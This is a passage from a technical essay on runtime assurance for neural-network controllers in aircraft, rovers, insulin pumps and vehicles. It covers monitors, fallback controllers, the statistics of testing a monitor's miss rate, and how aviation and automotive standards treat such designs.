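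Safe operation with a fallback is poor evidence that the network is safe without it. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues used two algorithms to train networks to balance a pendulum, with the fallback's action replacing every unrecoverable one. The networks learned only from these corrected actions. When the researchers tested the networks alone, both proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. Networks that had received a penalty for such proposals during training made none.

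The guarantee assumes that the monitor knows the system's full state and can predict the next state correctly. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing the full state from partial measurements is prone to error. A rover that measured an obstacle's distance as 0.6 metres when it was 0.3 metres could follow the rule exactly and still get too close.

### Two demonstrations on a runway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration with a taxiing aircraft. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and this estimate guided the steering. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance, one from satellite-navigation velocities, one by finding the centreline with ordinary image processing, and one from measured accelerations.

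The system relied on the monitor with the highest confidence at the time. It could command normal speed, a slower speed or a halt, depending on the aircraft's position and where it was likely to stop. Slowing down is useful because halving the speed cuts the braking distance by three quarters and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Slowing down also avoids unnecessary stops on a runway, where a stationary aircraft can be a hazard.

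To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no miss or false-alarm rates, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) analyses a similar network in a flight simulator. A run counted as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (about 12 metres) of the centreline. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Early-morning images were darker than the training images, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was in view. An analysis like this can show where the operational design domain should end.

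They also simulated dirt on the camera lens. It made little difference in many parts of the image but was dangerous near the horizon and the front wheel. Their monitor therefore weights each obstruction by its location and ignores brief disturbances. A monitor that reacted to every spot of a certain size would raise many needless alarms. They propose fallbacks ranging from estimating the position from past motion to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator. He and colleagues give no detection rates for this monitor either.

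Researchers have also tested runtime assurance in flight. Ancel (2024) describes drone tests in which the safety functions ran independently of the autopilot and could trigger a response automatically or through a pilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones to test neural controllers intended for spacecraft.

### When no fallback is safe

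Unlike a taxiing aircraft, an aircraft in flight can't stop. Similarly, the insulin pump that Phan and colleagues simulated can't take back a dose it has delivered. Their switching rule therefore blocks a dose if blood sugar would later fall below the safe range even with the pump turned off afterwards, which is the most cautious action available.

In their test, they deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and, after retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600. But the fallback, which turns off the pump, protects only against low blood sugar, and high blood sugar can also harm the patient.

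A fallback can also be too weak for the situation. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations of a mobile network, an attacker added real traffic to one cell. The fallback kept the network safe with up to 2 added sessions per period, but not with 5. The monitor had correct measurements and switched at the right time in both cases.

If no single fallback is always safe, engineers can restrict the system to situations in which one exists. A delivery drone, for example, could fly only along routes where it can always reach an emergency landing site. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks for a fallback while the system runs. The monitor accepts an action only if a complete safe plan would still be available afterwards. Otherwise, the system follows the last plan that passed. The fallback controller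 does not have to be proved safe in advance, so it can also be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, which provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

The right response also depends on what caused the alarm. A second sensor can replace a broken camera. But Ferreira and colleagues warn that if the alarm concerns an object of an unknown class, the response shouldn't depend on getting a better estimate of its class, because the correct class isn't one the network can output.

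Handing control to a person works as a fallback only if that person can react in time. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 200 metres in the ten seconds that a distracted driver might need. If neither the system nor a person can respond safely, developers can't count on the monitor in the safety case for that situation. They have to show that the network is reliable enough without it, or keep the system out of that situation.

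### From hazard to safe response

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole system is safe, because information can be lost or changed at each step between sensor and action. They use a Simplex design for the part of their proposal that operates at runtime. A safety argument based on a monitor needs evidence for each of these claims:

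| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The developers have identified the hazards | A hazard analysis, incident records and a search for situations that the analysis left out |
| The monitor observes signs of each hazard | Tests showing that each hazard changes the monitor's inputs, including when sensors are faulty |
| The monitor detects the hazard in time | The miss rate on failures of the current network, with late alarms counted as misses, and a limit on computing time |
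| The fallback works | A proof, or tests that start from the states in which alarms actually occur |
| False alarms don't create new hazards | The number of false alarms per hour and the harm that an unnecessary fallback can cause |

The first claim affects all the others, since nobody will test a monitor on an unlisted hazard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applied a formal method of hazard analysis to a neural autopilot for formation flight, to derive the safety limits that the runtime system must enforce. Ferreira and colleagues point out that standard methods can identify hazards in a machine learning system even where nobody can write a direct rule for detecting them.

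For the third claim, software can sometimes search for every possible miss. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* does this for all observation sequences up to a chosen length. The method requires a probability model of the system, so most neural monitors still need tests.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows how the third and fifth claims can conflict. Its monitor predicts whether a vehicle will still be able to complete its mission. Looking only one or two steps ahead made it react too late. The paper recommends looking four steps ahead, but on missions without injected faults, this setting triggered an average of 1.5 fallbacks per mission, and 17% of the missions failed. Looking eight steps ahead reduced the average to 0.33 fallbacks, and every mission succeeded. Apart from rounding, all the averages for fallbacks and mission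 success are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the test used only six missions per setting, too few to choose between the settings.

To combine the claims into one limit, we can add up the ways in which the monitor can fail:

rate of harm ≤ h(a + b + c) + gd

Here h is the rate of hazardous network failures, a is the chance that a failure leaves no sign in the monitor's inputs, b is the chance that the monitor misses it or reacts too late, and c is the chance that the fallback fails. The last term covers false alarms, which occur at rate g and each have a chance d of causing harm.

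Suppose the network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and a, b and c are 1%, 3% and 1%. Uncaught failures then cause harm at most 5 times in 100,000 hours, compared with up to 100 times without a monitor. If the monitor raises a false alarm every 10 hours and 1 in 10,000 false alarms causes harm, false alarms cause harm once in the same period. With a false alarm every hour, they would cause harm 10 times, twice the maximum for uncaught failures.

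The formula adds the probabilities, so it doesn't assume that the monitor's problems are independent. But a, b and c have to be measured on the network's actual failures, because the miss rate on those failures can differ from the average miss rate.

### How many failures a test needs

As calculated earlier, showing that a monitor meets a target miss rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 independent failures without a miss. For any target u, the number needed is

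n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − u), or roughly 3/u

If the plan allows for some misses, the test has to be larger:

| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | At most 1 miss | At most 2 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The smallest test, which allows no misses in 299 failures, is often a poor choice because a good monitor can easily fail it. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the target, would fail about 26% of the time. If the test instead allows one miss in 473 failures, the same monitor would fail about 8% of the time.

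The team has to choose the plan before the test begins. If it sees one miss among 299 failures and then extends the test to 473, the calculation doesn't account for the second chance to pass. A team that repairs the monitor after a miss also needs new failures for the next test, since the monitor has an advantage on the old ones. Testing more versions also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If ten versions each had a miss rate of exactly 1%, and the team tested each on 299 new failures, the chance that at least one would pass is 40%.

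The result applies only to failures like those in the test. Suppose a team injects six kinds of fault, 50 times each, and the monitor catches all 300. This supports a miss rate below 1% if the six kinds are equally common in service. But for any one kind, 50 catches support only a miss rate below 5.8%. If 5% of real failures are of a kind the team never tested, the monitor might miss all of them, and the upper limit on the overall miss rate rises from 1% to almost 6%.

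### Bounds for imperfect monitors

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes this mismatch in its guarantee. It limits the chance of a miss to

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where δ is the miss rate that the designer aims for and n is the number of recorded cases used to calibrate the monitor. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it compares the faults behind the calibration data with those in service. If δ is 1%, n is 99 and TV is 5%, the limit is 7%. Most of that comes from TV, which more calibration data from the same source wouldn't reduce. Designers can't measure TV for faults that have never occurred, so they have to argue that it is small.

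Sylvester Kaczmarek's 2026 paper, *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops*, also accounts for slow detection. According to Al-Eryani, it treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor with a measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and spread of detection delays, and derives an upper limit on the risk of failure over a fixed period. Al-Eryani calls this limit the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor, but notes that it assumes random errors with known rates, so it doesn't cover the attacks described earlier.

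Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods can't provide provable guarantees for such systems. Formal verification can't handle large networks, and failures are so easy to find that a perfect network seems unlikely for any real task. They propose aiming for statistical guarantees instead, first for the network and then for the system that contains it. Their measure of a network's reliability is

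failure probability = Σ (chance that input x occurs) × (1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0)

The first factor is the operational profile, which is how often each input occurs in service. Suppose a network is wrong on 0.1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. If 1% of images are foggy, it fails on about 0.3% of all images. If 10% are foggy, it fails on about 2.1%. A developer who moves the system to a foggier place therefore has to recalculate the guarantee, even though the network is the same. Bensalem and colleagues propose a way to carry such guarantees from the network up to the whole system, but it is still a research programme.

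### What official guidance asks for

Existing rules for aviation software fit neural networks poorly. Cofer explains that DO-178C, the main standard for such software, requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. For ordinary software, developers can trace each part of the code to a requirement. But a network's code reveals little about what it will do, because training data largely determine its behaviour (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*). With runtime assurance, developers can instead argue that the monitor and the fallback limit the consequences if the network behaves unexpectedly.

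The table lists several newer documents that address this problem. The first four concern aircraft and the last two concern road vehicles. EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Drafts and proposals may have advanced since the dates shown.

| Document | Status | Relevance to monitors |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary standard, published in 2017 and revised in 2021 | Describes how monitors and fallbacks can limit the behaviour of a complex function |
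| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, published in 2024 | Asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the ranges and distribution for which they have established the network's performance |
| EASA's proposal on AI trustworthiness | Draft, published for comment in November 2025 | Would give guidance of this kind a more formal status |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Still a draft in 2025 | Sets out a development process for aviation products that use machine learning |
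| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 | Covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector's poor performance in fog |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, published in December 2024 | Adapts existing safety methods for cars to AI, including the safety argument and monitoring after release |

None of these documents is legally binding. Developers must satisfy the regulator that the aircraft or vehicle is safe, and a regulator can accept a voluntary standard as one way of doing so. According to Cofer in 2020, the aim of ASTM F3269 was to persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration to accept its monitors and architecture as sufficient. Drone developers could then change the complex function without having the whole vehicle certified again. Skipping recertification would be reasonable for a switching rule that works with any network, but risky for a monitor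 whose miss rate depends on the network.

EASA's concept paper comes closest to recommending a support check, because it mentions the distribution of inputs as well as their ranges, but it doesn't set a maximum miss rate for the check. Bensalem and colleagues similarly complained that the guidelines and standards available in 2023 gave high-level principles and left the methods open to interpretation.

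### Can the monitor carry the main safety claim?

Supporters of runtime assurance hold that a simple, verified monitor can justify the main safety claim, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. Cofer's architecture, the Simplex designs, and Littlewood and Rushby's argument about a possibly perfect monitor all follow this approach. Others hold that a monitor, especially a learned one, can only support evidence gathered before deployment.

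The number of test hours needed gives some support to the second view. If a system is allowed to cause harm at most once in a million hours, showing this directly at 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours of testing with no harm observed. With a monitor that misses 1% of failures, the network itself is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours. Showing that takes only about 30,000 hours, so the monitor appears to reduce the testing a hundredfold.

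But the team also has to show that the monitor misses only 1% of failures, which takes 299 failures. If the network fails once in 10,000 hours, collecting them in normal operation takes about 3 million hours, as long as the direct test. The saving disappears for any choice of rates. If the network fails at rate f and the monitor misses a share u of failures,

hours to collect 3/u failures = 3/(uf) = hours to test the whole system directly

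The team can save time only by producing failures faster than they occur naturally, through simulation or injected faults. The argument then depends on how closely those failures resemble the ones that occur in service. That resemblance is hard to establish for a learned monitor that reads camera images, so I think the monitor's measured miss rate should be only supporting evidence for the main claim.

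A verified rule avoids much of this problem. If the team has proved that the rule raises an alarm whenever a measured distance is too short, it doesn't need 299 network failures to test that step. It still has to test the distance sensor, but it can do so on every journey, whether or not the network fails. These tests should include the conditions in which the network is most likely to fail, since the sensor may be less accurate there too. The team can therefore base the safety case's main claim on the monitor when a simple rule can detect the hazard and a fallback can handle it.

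Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They can for a rover that has to avoid walls, but a monitor for a system that has to recognise a person in a camera image may need its own network. The rule for switching to the fallback can also be a network. Lazarus (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a learned rule consistently outperformed a human-designed one. However, the learned rule needs the same kind of evidence as the network it supervises.

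Cofer's taxiing system used a learned component in a less critical role. This component checked whether the camera image resembled the network's training data, and its result helped determine when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing. Three conventional monitors were responsible for slowing or stopping the aircraft.
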